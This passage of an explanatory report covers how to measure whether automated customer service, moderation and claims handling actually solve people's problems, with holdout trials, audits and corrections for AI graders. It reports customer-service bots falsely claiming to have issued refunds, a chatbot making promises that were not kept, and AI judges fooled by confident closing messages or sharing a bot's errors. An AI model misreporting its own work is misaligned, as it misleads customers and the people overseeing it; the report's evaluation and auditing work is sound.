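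| Repeat-contact rate | People who return with the same problem through any channel ÷ everyone whose case the organisation closed | Misses people who give up |
| Abandonment rate | People who leave before getting an answer or reaching a person ÷ everyone who asked for help | Some leave because they found the answer elsewhere |
| Time to a solution | Problems solved within a set time of the first contact ÷ all problems | Requires linking every contact about the same problem |
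| Time to reach a person | People who reach someone within a set time of asking ÷ everyone who asked for a person | Misses people who couldn't find out how to ask |

The denominator of the resolution rate matters most. If 1,000 people ask for help, 350 might confirm a solution, 150 might say they still have the problem, and 500 might not reply. Goerz's formula, which leaves out people who don't reply, gives 70%. Dividing by everyone who asked gives 35%. The true rate could be from 35% to 85%, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply had their problem solved. An honest report would give all three counts.

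The organisation can often use its own records to find out what happened to some of the customers it hasn't heard from. The records may show whether a refund reached the customer's bank or whether the customer logged in after a password reset. Staff can then phone a sample of the remaining customers.

The period for counting repeat contacts should start when the organisation was due to act. Beijing Review's *The AI service paradox* (2026) describes a chatbot that promised a Chinese consumer a compensation coupon within 24 hours. The coupon never came, and a human agent refused to honour the promise because "the AI's response does not count". The customer had no reason to complain until the 24 hours had passed.

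Average time to a solution is misleading because it leaves out unsolved problems, which have no finishing time. A company might solve 60 of every 100 problems within a day, another 20 within a week, and 20 never. If it also gives up on the 20 slower ones, its average time improves. The share solved within a week would show the decline, from 80% to 60%.

Timing also has to continue when one team passes a case to another. Cohn (2026), in *IRS referrals get bogged down*, reports that the US tax agency's process for referring taxpayers' inquiries between units can delay or lose referrals. If a unit stopped timing at the referral, it would record a lost inquiry as handled quickly.

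Reaching a person doesn't always help either. Beijing Review describes a shopper in Xuzhou, surnamed Wu, who was trying to return a purchase. She could barely see the button for a human agent, and the agent she reached kept repeating scripted phrases. After more than an hour, she got someone on the phone who solved the problem in a few sentences. The best measure would be the time from her first attempt to find a person until she reached one who could approve the return.

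### Content moderation

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Sampled views that show rule-breaking content ÷ all sampled views | Gives little weight to harm that few people see |
| Missed violations | Rule-breaking posts left up ÷ all rule-breaking posts, including removed ones | Rare violations require very large samples |
| Wrongful removals | Posts removed by mistake ÷ all removed posts, reported with the total number of mistakes | A platform can lower it by removing only obvious violations |
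| Time to restoration | Posts and accounts restored within a set time ÷ all those the platform is known to have removed by mistake | Covers only the mistakes somebody finds |

Prevalence counts views, so a crude joke viewed a million times adds a million times as much to it as a death threat that only its target reads. A platform therefore also needs to know what share of threats it missed, however many people saw them.

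Platforms should report missed violations by severity and language, because an overall figure can hide a language in which moderation barely works. If a platform misses 10% of 90,000 rule-breaking posts in English and 60% of 10,000 in another language, its overall miss rate is 15%, and few English speakers would notice the problem.

The count of wrongful removals should include posts that the platform hides without deleting. Meta employees said its AI models were hiding harmless posts in this way. Wrongful account removals should be counted separately, because a person who loses an account may also lose years of photos or a source of income.

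The platform should measure restoration time from the removal, not the appeal. A post announcing a demonstration has no value once the demonstration is over, even if the platform grants the appeal within an hour. If a routine check finds a wrongful removal that nobody appealed, the platform should restore that post and include it in the figures too.

### Claims

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
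|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | Decisions that an independent reviewer agrees with ÷ all decisions reviewed | Easy cases dominate, and experts may disagree on hard ones |
| Wrongful denials | Valid claims refused ÷ all valid claims | Needs complete records, which the insurer may not have |
| Wrongful payments | Invalid claims paid ÷ all claims paid | Counts a $50 mistake the same as a $50,000 one, unless also reported in money |
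| Delay | Valid claims paid, or care begun, within a set time of the first request ÷ all valid claims | Claimants or their doctors cause some of the delay |
| Harm while waiting | People who suffer a listed harm while they wait ÷ everyone who waits | Some would have come to harm anyway |

The share of correct decisions is not enough by itself, because it counts all mistakes equally. If two insurers each receive 1,000 claims, of which 900 are valid, one might pay every claim while the other refuses 60 valid claims and pays 40 invalid ones. Each makes 100 mistakes, so 90% of its decisions are correct. But the second insurer has refused valid claims from 60 people, and the first has paid 60 more invalid claims. Which is better depends on what the claims were for, and judging that requires separate figures for the two kinds of mistake.

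The second insurer wrongly denies 6.7% of valid claims, but those wrongful denials make up half of all its denials. A claimant would want the first figure, which is the chance that the insurer will refuse a valid claim, while a manager deciding whether to recheck every denial would want the second.

Reviewers should judge each decision twice, once using only the file the insurer had and once using the complete facts. If a denial was reasonable given the file but wrong given the complete facts, the original reviewer may have done nothing wrong, but the insurer probably needs to get better at requesting missing documents.

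Harm to patients waiting for a health insurer's approval can include going to hospital, giving up on treatment or borrowing money to pay for it. The insurer already has some of this information, since it receives hospital claims for patients whose requests are still pending. To tell whether delays lead to more hospital stays, it would have to compare these patients with similar ones whose requests it approved quickly, because people who need a nursing home, for example, are often frail enough to end up in hospital anyway.

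### Pairing each proxy with a check

Proxy metrics are useful for running a service from day to day, so organisations need not stop collecting them. The table pairs each common proxy metric with a measure that would show whether an improvement was real.

| Service | Proxy metric | Outcome measure that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Containment or deflection rate | Confirmed resolution rate among everyone who asked for help |
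| Customer service | Average speed of answer | Time to reach a person, counting callbacks and people who gave up |
| Customer service | Length of a call or chat | Time to a solution across all contacts |
| Customer service | Cost per contact | Number of problems solved, and repeat contacts |
| Customer service | Satisfaction score | Confirmed resolution rate, including a sample of people who skipped the survey |
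| Moderation | Posts removed | Wrongful removals and missed violations |
| Moderation | Proactive rate | Missed violations and prevalence |
| Moderation | Enforcement precision | Missed violations |
| Moderation | User reports closed | Missed violations among reported posts |
| Claims | Claims processed | Correct decisions |
| Claims | Days to a decision | Days from first request to payment or care, including appeals |
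| Claims | Overturn rate | Wrongful denials, including those nobody appealed |
| Claims | Money saved by denials | Wrongful denials and harm while waiting |
| Claims | Fraud cases found | Share of accusations that complete records support |

Some developers already report transfer rates together with resolution rates. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2026) presents a customer-service model called OlaMind. In live tests, OlaMind lowered the rate of transfers to people by 6.6% and raised issue resolution by 23.67% compared with the existing system. The rise in resolutions suggests that the bot didn't reduce transfers just by ignoring requests for a person, provided the developers didn't count every chat without a transfer as resolved.

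### Results by type of case and group

To support a proposed rule on automated customer service, New York City cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which resolution rates varied widely by type of case. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that customers who used a chatbot got returns and cancellations resolved 58% of the time, but billing disputes only 17% of the time. Bots are much more capable now, so both rates may be out of date. But billing disputes often require someone to decide who is right and give money back, and many companies still don't let a bot do that.

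At those rates, a bot that handled equal numbers of returns and billing disputes would resolve 37.5% of them overall. If returns grew to 90% of the total, perhaps after a holiday sale, the overall rate would rise to 53.9%, even though the separate rates would still be 58% for returns and 17% for billing disputes.

A company could start with a few categories: simple questions, routine changes, disputes about money, and loss of access to an account or service. Urgent or sensitive cases should have their own category. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on customer service chatbots, describes endless automated replies as especially harmful to people who need help with legal rights, disputed debts or healthcare.

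Results should also be split by group, because the people who most need a service may be the least able to deal with its automation. In Medicare Advantage, for example, insurers refused skilled nursing care most often to people who already lived in a nursing home. Brinsa points out that a process that rewards persistence favours people with free time. Someone with only a lunch break to dispute a charge may give up, while a retired customer with the same problem keeps calling and gets the money back.

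Organisations often don't know which customers have a disability or struggle to read, and asking everyone would be intrusive. They can use what they already record, such as the customer's language or a request for large print, and add a voluntary question to follow-up calls. They can also pay people from these groups to test the service. Monthly results for small groups vary a lot, so it is better to combine several months before drawing conclusions. It is also better not to publish figures so small that they identify someone.

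### Rare but severe failures

A bot that correctly tells 100,000 people when their parcels will arrive and wrongly locks ten people out of their bank accounts has an error rate of about 0.01%. An average won't show the harm to those ten people, even if some of them can't pay their rent.

Before it automates anything, an organisation should write down which failures it considers severe, then count and investigate every case. A bank might list customers who lose access to their money for more than a day. A platform might list credible threats it left up after the victim reported them, and an insurer might list patients who went to hospital after it wrongly ended their care. A benefits agency should put false accusations of fraud, like those in Michigan, at the top of its list.

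Ordinary records can make a severe failure look trivial. Brinsa describes a public comment on New York's proposal in which an anonymous person said they would rather spend three hours in standstill traffic than return a missed call from their pharmacy. Returning it meant yelling at an AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave a message. If that person hangs up, the phone system will record one abandoned call, but they could go without their medicine.

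Random checks rarely find rare, severe failures. If an organisation checks 1,000 random cases and finds no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 people in every million. Staff also have to search complaints, lawsuits, press reports and their own colleagues' warnings. A rising count of failures may mean only that staff are searching harder, so the organisation should record how it found each case.

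### What new rules require

New rules on automated customer service mostly concern whether people can reach a human. On October 20, 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed the rule most relevant to outcomes. The department will take public comments until December (Newsroom America, *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal*, 2026). The rule would apply to phone menus as well as AI chatbots. It would require both to help people in a "reasonable and timely manner" and to avoid repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect answers (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026).

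As Brinsa describes the proposal, the city would presume that a business was breaking the rule if its automated system offered no way to reach a person, although the business could argue otherwise. Customers would normally need only a single step, such as pressing 0, to join a queue and get an estimated wait. When no one is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer an alternative, such as an email address or a callback. Violators would owe restitution to the people they harmed, plus fines that start at $525 and rise to $3,500 for repeat offenders.

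Businesses would also have to produce two figures at least annually. One is the number of interactions that the automated system resolved without handing the customer to an employee, and the other is the number that came from customers who had already used the system within the past 72 hours. New York's rule would therefore partly measure outcomes. But the first figure will mean little if businesses can count a customer's silence as a resolution, and the second will miss customers who gave up, waited a week or went to a shop.

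The proposal also requires logs of individual interactions. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, the site that published Brinsa's article, the logs would distinguish between customers who reached a person, joined a queue or got an alternative. They would not show whether that person then corrected the charge. Adding a field to record whether the customer's problem was solved, and who confirmed it, would fill most of this gap.

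California has already passed a law, but its standards cover only access to a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), when a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep each later wait to 15 minutes and the total to an hour. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law.

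A company could comply with the law by quickly connecting customers to someone with no power to help them. The law also leaves out services that are free or have a free option, so it probably doesn't help people who lose a free social media account by mistake. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care, billing or prior authorization.

In a letter about an earlier version of the bill, CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, and its allies argued that time limits would rush agents and cause errors. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a version that allowed only five minutes to reach a person. The final limits are looser, but the objection is sound for any company that measures only time. Checking how many calls solved the customer's problem would show whether agents were hurrying people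 off the phone.

Internet Info Agency's *China's First National Standard for Human-AI Customer Service Collaboration Takes Effect* (2026) reports that China's first national standard on how AI and human customer service should work together took effect on September 1, 2026. Under the standard, companies should make the route to a human agent easy to see, give simple inquiries to AI and have people handle complex ones first. Beijing Review adds that the agent should receive the full history of the conversation, so the customer doesn't have to explain the problem again. These requirements for access and process are sensible, but they don't measure how many problems a company solves.

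The standard is also voluntary, although a lawyer quoted by Beijing Review expects regulators and courts to use it as a benchmark. *Research on the Implementation Mechanism of International Standards* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 organisations connected with contact centres about similar voluntary standards. Those that had implemented the standards more fully reported better results, but knowing about the standards and approving of them did not in itself lead organisations to implement them. The sample is small and the results are self-reported, but the survey is a reason not to assume that Chinese companies will follow the new standard just because they have heard of it.

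Rules on insurance claims tend to measure speed. Claims Journal's *Washington Updates Insurance Claims Handling Rules, Deadlines* (2026) reports that Washington State has set new deadlines for insurers, including deadlines for responding to policyholders. Deadlines help people whose claims would otherwise sit in a queue, but an insurer can meet them by wrongly denying claims. The accuracy indicators that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for content moderation come closer to measuring outcomes.

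### Slow, costly and open to gaming

One reasonable objection managers have to outcome measures is that the results arrive too late. A containment rate is available within minutes, while a seven-day repeat-contact rate takes at least a week and harm to patients may take months to appear. Proxy metrics are better for spotting sudden faults. If containment jumps from 70% to 95% at noon, the transfer button has probably broken. But decisions to dismiss staff, extend a bot to harder cases or renew a vendor's contract can usually wait a few weeks for better evidence.

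Checking customer service cases is fairly inexpensive. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends ten minutes on each of 200 cases a month, the work costs about $1,300. The invented company in the earlier example saved $34,000 a month with its bot, so it would spend about 4% of the savings to find out whether they were real. Claims are more expensive to check because a doctor or nurse may need an hour to read a long file, but a wrong decision can also do the patient far more harm. For a bot that only gives out opening hours, an occasional check is enough.

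The objection about gaming is harder to answer, because Goodhart's law applies to outcome measures too. Staff who want a low repeat-contact rate can label a returning customer's problem as new, or make it difficult for customers to get back in touch. An insurer can reduce wrongful denials to zero by paying every claim. A manager can choose friendly customers for the follow-up calls.

Measures are harder to manipulate in pairs, since a service that paid every claim to avoid wrongful refusals would make more wrongful payments. It also helps if the people who check the cases work outside the department that runs the service and their bonuses don't depend on the result. Organisations should be careful about attaching large bonuses to any of these numbers, because an outcome measure that nobody has much reason to manipulate is more useful than a slightly better one that managers' pay depends on.

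### A short set for a small organisation

A shop or charity with a few hundred contacts a month can't afford all of this, and doesn't need it. For customer service, four numbers would do:

- how many of 30 randomly chosen people, phoned a week later, say their problem is solved;
- how many people came back within seven days with the same problem, by phone, email or chat;
- how many asked for a person and didn't reach one by the end of the next working day;
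- how many severe failures occurred, with a manager reading every case.

The 30 calls would take about two and a half hours if each lasted five minutes. If 24 people say yes, the rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. After three months, with 90 calls, the margin would be about 8 points, small enough to detect a serious decline but not a slight one. People who don't pick up should stay in the count as unknown.

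Each month, a small online forum could have a second moderator look at 20 removed posts and 20 reported posts that were left up, and note how long it took to restore any removed by mistake. A small insurer or benefits office could have someone who didn't make the original decisions reread 20 denials and 20 approvals, contact the claimants if documents are missing, and record how many days each valid claim took from first request to payment.

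## How to tell whether automation changed the outcome

If a shop phones 30 customers and 24 say their problem is solved, the shop knows roughly how well its service works. To find out whether its new bot raised or lowered the share of problems solved, it also needs to estimate what would have happened to the same customers without the bot.

### Keeping some cases on the old process

The most reliable way to estimate the effect of automation is to keep a randomly chosen set of cases, called a holdout group, on the old process and compare their outcomes with those of the automated cases. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar on average, even in ways the company never recorded, such as how patient people are.

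Suppose that in one month 20,000 people ask a company for refunds it owes them. The company sends a random 2,000 to its staff, as before, and the other 18,000 to a new bot. Four weeks later it checks its payment records to see who got the money.

| | Old process | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Gave up | 200 | 3,600 |
| Got the refund | 1,620 | 13,248 |
| Success rate among those who didn't give up | 90% | 92% |
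| Success rate among everyone assigned | 81% | 73.6% |

Among everyone assigned, the bot did worse by 7.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. It looks slightly better among people who stayed to the end, but its customers gave up twice as often. With a holdout of only 200 people, the margin would have been about 5.5 points, so the test could have missed a drop of four or five points.

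*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) defines intention-to-treat analysis as comparing everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they used the tool. A customer assigned to the bot who gets around it and reaches an employee still counts in the bot's group. Counting these customers this way dilutes the measured effect of using the bot, but it gives the effect of introducing the bot, which is what the company has to decide whether to do.

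The company should assign each person, rather than each contact, to the bot or the old process, so that someone who calls three times gets the same process each time. Even then the groups can affect each other. If the bot takes most of the work, staff will answer customers on the old process faster than they used to, and that process will look better than it was. To address this, the company can assign whole service centres instead, a unit of randomisation that *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) discusses. But ten centres provide much less information than 20,000 individually assigned customers, because everyone at a centre shares the same managers and local problems.

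*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other threats, including updates to the AI during the trial and people in the comparison group who use AI on their own. For example, an employee handling holdout cases might paste a customer's question into a public chatbot.

#### How long to follow people

Early results can fade. In a Microsoft test described in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), people who saw a new information page after a software update viewed fewer pages in the first week, but the difference was no longer statistically significant by the end of the third week.

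It seems rare for a test's long-term results to completely reverse its short-term ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It cites an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve quality. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality checks, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

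These experiments measured product use, not whether people solved their problems. But customers may also take months to leave a company whose support has got worse. A company could make its first decision after four to eight weeks and keep a small holdout for a year. By then it will have updated the bot several times, so the year's result will reflect all those versions.

A long holdout needs a question to answer and an end date. According to *SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, most long-term holdouts ended without anyone learning anything. Some sellers now include tools for running holdouts. Decagon, which sells AI support agents, offers tests on live traffic with a permanent control group, but the results it advertises are satisfaction and deflection. A buyer would need to add an outcome measure and make sure the control group gets the old process rather than an older version of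 the bot.

### Auditing decisions that nobody contested

A platform can have people review a random share of posts, and an insurer can do the same with claims. But neither has a payment record that shows whether a decision was right, so someone has to judge a sample of the decisions.

Suppose an insurer issued 10,000 denials last year that nobody appealed. Independent clinicians reread a random 900 and find that 90 were wrong, or 10%. The 95% margin of error is

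1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 900) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percentage points, so probably between 800 and 1,200 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. The margin depends mostly on how many cases the clinicians read. Reading 900 out of a million would give nearly the same precision, while cutting the margin to 1 point would take 3,600.

Because random checks rarely find severe failures, the organisation should also oversample, which means auditing more of the cases that look risky.

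Suppose a bank has 100,000 closed cases, of which 5,000 have a warning sign such as a locked account. It audits 600 of those 5,000 and finds 24 severe failures. It also audits 300 of the other 95,000 and finds none. A simple random sample of 900 cases would have included only about 45 with a warning sign and about two severe failures.

The audit found failures in 24 of 900 cases, or 2.7%, but this far overstates the overall rate because the bank deliberately sampled risky cases more heavily. To correct for this, the bank weights each audited case by the number of cases it represents. Each risky case represents 5,000 ÷ 600, or about 8.3 cases, so the 24 failures represent about 200, or 0.2% of all cases. The estimate is less certain for ordinary cases, because finding no failures among the 300 audited is consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, or 950 more failures.

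Reweighting a sample to match the full collection it came from can change a result substantially. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, two people checked a language model's labels of whether the user's task had been completed. One agreed with the model on 52% of the sampled conversations and the other on 39%. After reweighting, estimated agreement across the full collection was 72% for the first person and 81% for the second.

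The two people agreed on only 62% of labels. They often differed over conversations without a real task, such as when a user typed "Hi" and got a greeting back. An organisation can prevent much of this by writing down what counts as solved, testing the definition on 50 cases, and asking a third person to settle disagreements.

### Checking an AI grader against people

An AI grader can read every conversation, but its mistakes distort the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical researchers developed for imperfect screening tests:

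true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the share of solved cases that the grader marks as solved, and specificity is the share of unsolved cases that it marks as unsolved. The company estimates both by having people label some of the same cases. If the grader marks 80% of cases as solved, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the true rate is

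(0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 77%

The raw figure is only 3 points too high because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. They cancel less when the service solves fewer cases. If the company solved 40% of cases, the raw figure from the same grader would be 56%. A real fall of 37 points, from 77% to 40%, would therefore look like a fall of 24 points, from 80% to 56%.

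The correction also has a margin of error. With human labels for 100 solved and 100 unsolved cases, it would be about 6 points in this example, however many conversations the grader read. The company would get about the same margin if people labelled 200 random cases and it ignored the grader. With a grader whose specificity was 0.95, the correction's margin would fall to about 4 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges with the correction on a benchmark where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and found that human labels alone were more precise than any of them. On another benchmark, even a small model was good enough to help.

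#### Separate corrections for bots and staff

A bot's confident prose may make a grader more likely to mistake a failure for a success. In this invented example, the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both groups, but it recognises fewer of the bot's failures.

| | Staff | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Cases actually solved | 80% | 75% |
| Grader's specificity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Grader's raw result | 78% | 81% |
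| Corrected using the error rates for staff | 80% | 84% |
| Corrected using separate error rates | 80% | 75% |

Correcting an AI grader's scores the same way for both systems makes the comparison less accurate than leaving them uncorrected. In real data from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one language model was 4.8 points more accurate than another on biology questions, but an AI grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each system and being cautious about any result when the grader is poor.

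### When the grader has the same blind spots

Suppose a shop gives customers 30 days to return a purchase, but its bot misreads the limit as 14 days. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will mark the resulting wrongful refusals as correct.

Language models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common. When one model graded the others, it tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, especially if they came from the same company.

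Using several graders helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about as much as

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be debatable, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, but independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake.

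Buying the grader from a different company may not solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors made by a different kind of AI judge. Checking the models' answers for contradictions can also miss such errors, because a shared mistake can be consistent, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

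The correction formula can account for errors that the bot and the grader share if people label a random sample of the bot's actual cases and check them against the real policy. Wrongful refusals that the grader missed will then lower its measured specificity. The company has to repeat this check whenever the policy, the bot or the grader changes. The same applies to a platform that uses AI both to moderate posts and to measure what moderation missed, as Meta now does.

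#### Looking beyond the conversation

Some failures cannot be detected from the bot's messages alone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail cases, the bot claimed to have done something it had not, such as issue a refund. AI judges were poor at spotting this, with none scoring above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they treated confident closing messages as evidence of success.

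With one conversation in ten flagged for human review, a much simpler program trained on cases with known outcomes caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. The program worked less well when moved from airlines to retail or the reverse, so a company would have to train it on its own cases. The AI judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may miss fewer false claims.

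Giving a judge better information can also help. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into a simulated refund desk, such as paying without checking whether the customer was eligible. When the fault didn't change the bot's reply, a judge given only the request and the reply couldn't tell the faulty case from the correct one. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 correct cases. It still missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to the replies.

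A judge that raises no false alarms on 100 correct cases could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If only 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of its warnings could then be false.

Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports a test on summaries of 522 support cases, in which an AI judge matched an expert auditor's verdicts better than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure. A company should therefore have experienced staff label the cases, and let an AI grader take over routine checks once its verdicts agree well with those labels.

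### Comparing before and after

A company that has already moved everyone to the bot can only compare results from before and after, unless it moves some customers back. The before-and-after comparison can mislead if the mix of cases changed between the two periods.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 6,000, of which 90% solved | 8,000, of which 88% solved |
| Hard cases | 4,000, of which 60% solved | 2,000, of which 55% solved |
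| All cases | 78% solved | 81.4% solved |
| All cases, using the old mix | 78% solved | 74.8% solved |

The company solved a smaller share of both kinds of case, but its overall rate rose because more of the cases were simple. To adjust for this, it applies the new success rates to the old mix:

0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 55% = 74.8%

The adjusted rate fell by 3.2 points. The company must sort cases the same way in both periods, using only what it knew at first contact. If it labels a case as hard because the bot failed, the adjustment will hide the bot's failures.

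Adjusting for the mix doesn't remove the effect of other changes, such as the extra phone staff at the Social Security Administration, but a comparison group helps estimate it. If the adjusted rate also fell by 2 points in a region that hadn't yet introduced the bot, the bot probably accounts for only about 1.2 of the 3.2 points. This assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the bot, which is more believable if the company chose the first region at random.

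When a definition changes, staff should score a sample of old cases under the new definition, or score new cases under both definitions for a few months. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of a change in the results came from the service.

### Who checks, and when to stop

The people who draw the sample shouldn't work for the vendor or the department that runs the service, because either could pick cases that make the service look good. The vendor should supply its logs but not write the grader's instructions. Experienced staff can judge the cases, preferably without knowing whether a person or a bot handled them, as operators did at T-Tech.

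The organisation should choose its main measure before launch. If a manager watches ten unrelated measures and the bot has no effect on any of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. Checking the results every day and ending the test when they look good also makes false successes more likely.

For the refund bot, the company might decide that it could accept a loss of at most 2 points in the share of people who get their money within four weeks. Its rules could be:

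- expand the bot if the whole 95% interval is better than a 2-point loss;
- return customers to staff if the whole interval is worse than a 2-point loss;
- otherwise, keep the trial at its current size until a fixed date, then return to the old process unless the result has become clear;
- return a type of case to staff the same day if the bot causes a severe failure that nobody can promptly fix.

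The trial's result was a loss of between 5.6 and 9.2 points, so the second rule would apply. The first rule also prevents the common mistake of expanding because a small trial found "no significant difference". A trial with a margin of error of 5.5 points could easily find no significant difference when the real loss was 4 points.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level than usual, 0.005, for new claims. That is sensible for a company that wants to advertise an improvement, but it would be a mistake to wait for such strong evidence before stopping something that seems to be hurting people.

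Releasing a change in stages limits the damage it can do. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes a change that researchers first gave to a small group of users for a week. When the main metrics didn't fall significantly, they gave it to about eight times as many users. After choosing a version for everyone, they ran another experiment to check whether launching it was the right decision.

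#### Enough staff to go back

A stopping rule works only if enough staff remain to take over from the bot. Suppose each employee can handle 500 contacts a month, and a company cuts its staff from 20 to 9 after its bot takes over most contacts. If the bot then turns out to be bad at billing disputes, the company needs four more trained people to handle the 2,000 disputes it gets each month. Hiring and training them might take months, and customers would keep getting bad answers in the meantime.

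The company could instead keep 13 employees until the trial is over, then reduce the number by not replacing people who leave. The four extra employees could handle the holdout cases and the audits, which would also keep them in practice. The company also needs to keep its old manuals up to date and make sure it can still route calls to people.

### Objections to holdouts and audits

Before the trial, nobody knows whether the new service is better, and people in the holdout get what everyone got a month earlier. Without a holdout, the company exposes all its customers to a process it hasn't tested properly. Some managers object that a holdout denies people a better service. This objection becomes stronger as evidence for the new service builds up, so the trial needs an end date. If a new system clearly prevents serious harm, such as theft from customers' accounts, keeping people off it just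 to measure the benefit would be wrong.

Consent is a harder problem, because customers rarely know they are in a trial and people applying for public benefits can't go elsewhere. An agency should announce the trial, ask someone independent to review it, let anyone in either group reach an employee, and make sure both processes meet its legal duties. If the agency can't introduce a system everywhere at once, choosing the order at random is at least as fair as starting with the most convenient offices. Facebook's holdout is harder to defend, because it removed protections that other users already had.

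Holdouts also cost money. Sigerson and colleagues mention the engineering work and the cost of withholding a better product. The company in the earlier example, with 10,000 contacts a month, spent $8 per contact before it had a bot and $4.60 afterwards. Having staff handle 1,000 contacts a month would cost an extra $3,400, a tenth of what the bot saves. If the company's records showed which cases were solved, one month would be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 85% to about 80%.

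Audits of medical claims are more expensive. Paying a clinician $60 an hour to spend an hour on each of 900 denials would cost $54,000. A large insurer can afford that, while a small one could review 100 files and accept a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Reviewers also have to read private records, so the organisation should limit who sees them and remove names where it can.

Lawyers may worry that an audit will create evidence against the organisation, and it probably will. An insurer that finds 90 wrong denials in a sample of 900 has to correct those 90, and it then knows there are probably about 900 more among the files nobody read. But those patients went without payment whether or not anyone counted them, and their number grows as long as the insurer keeps making the same mistake.
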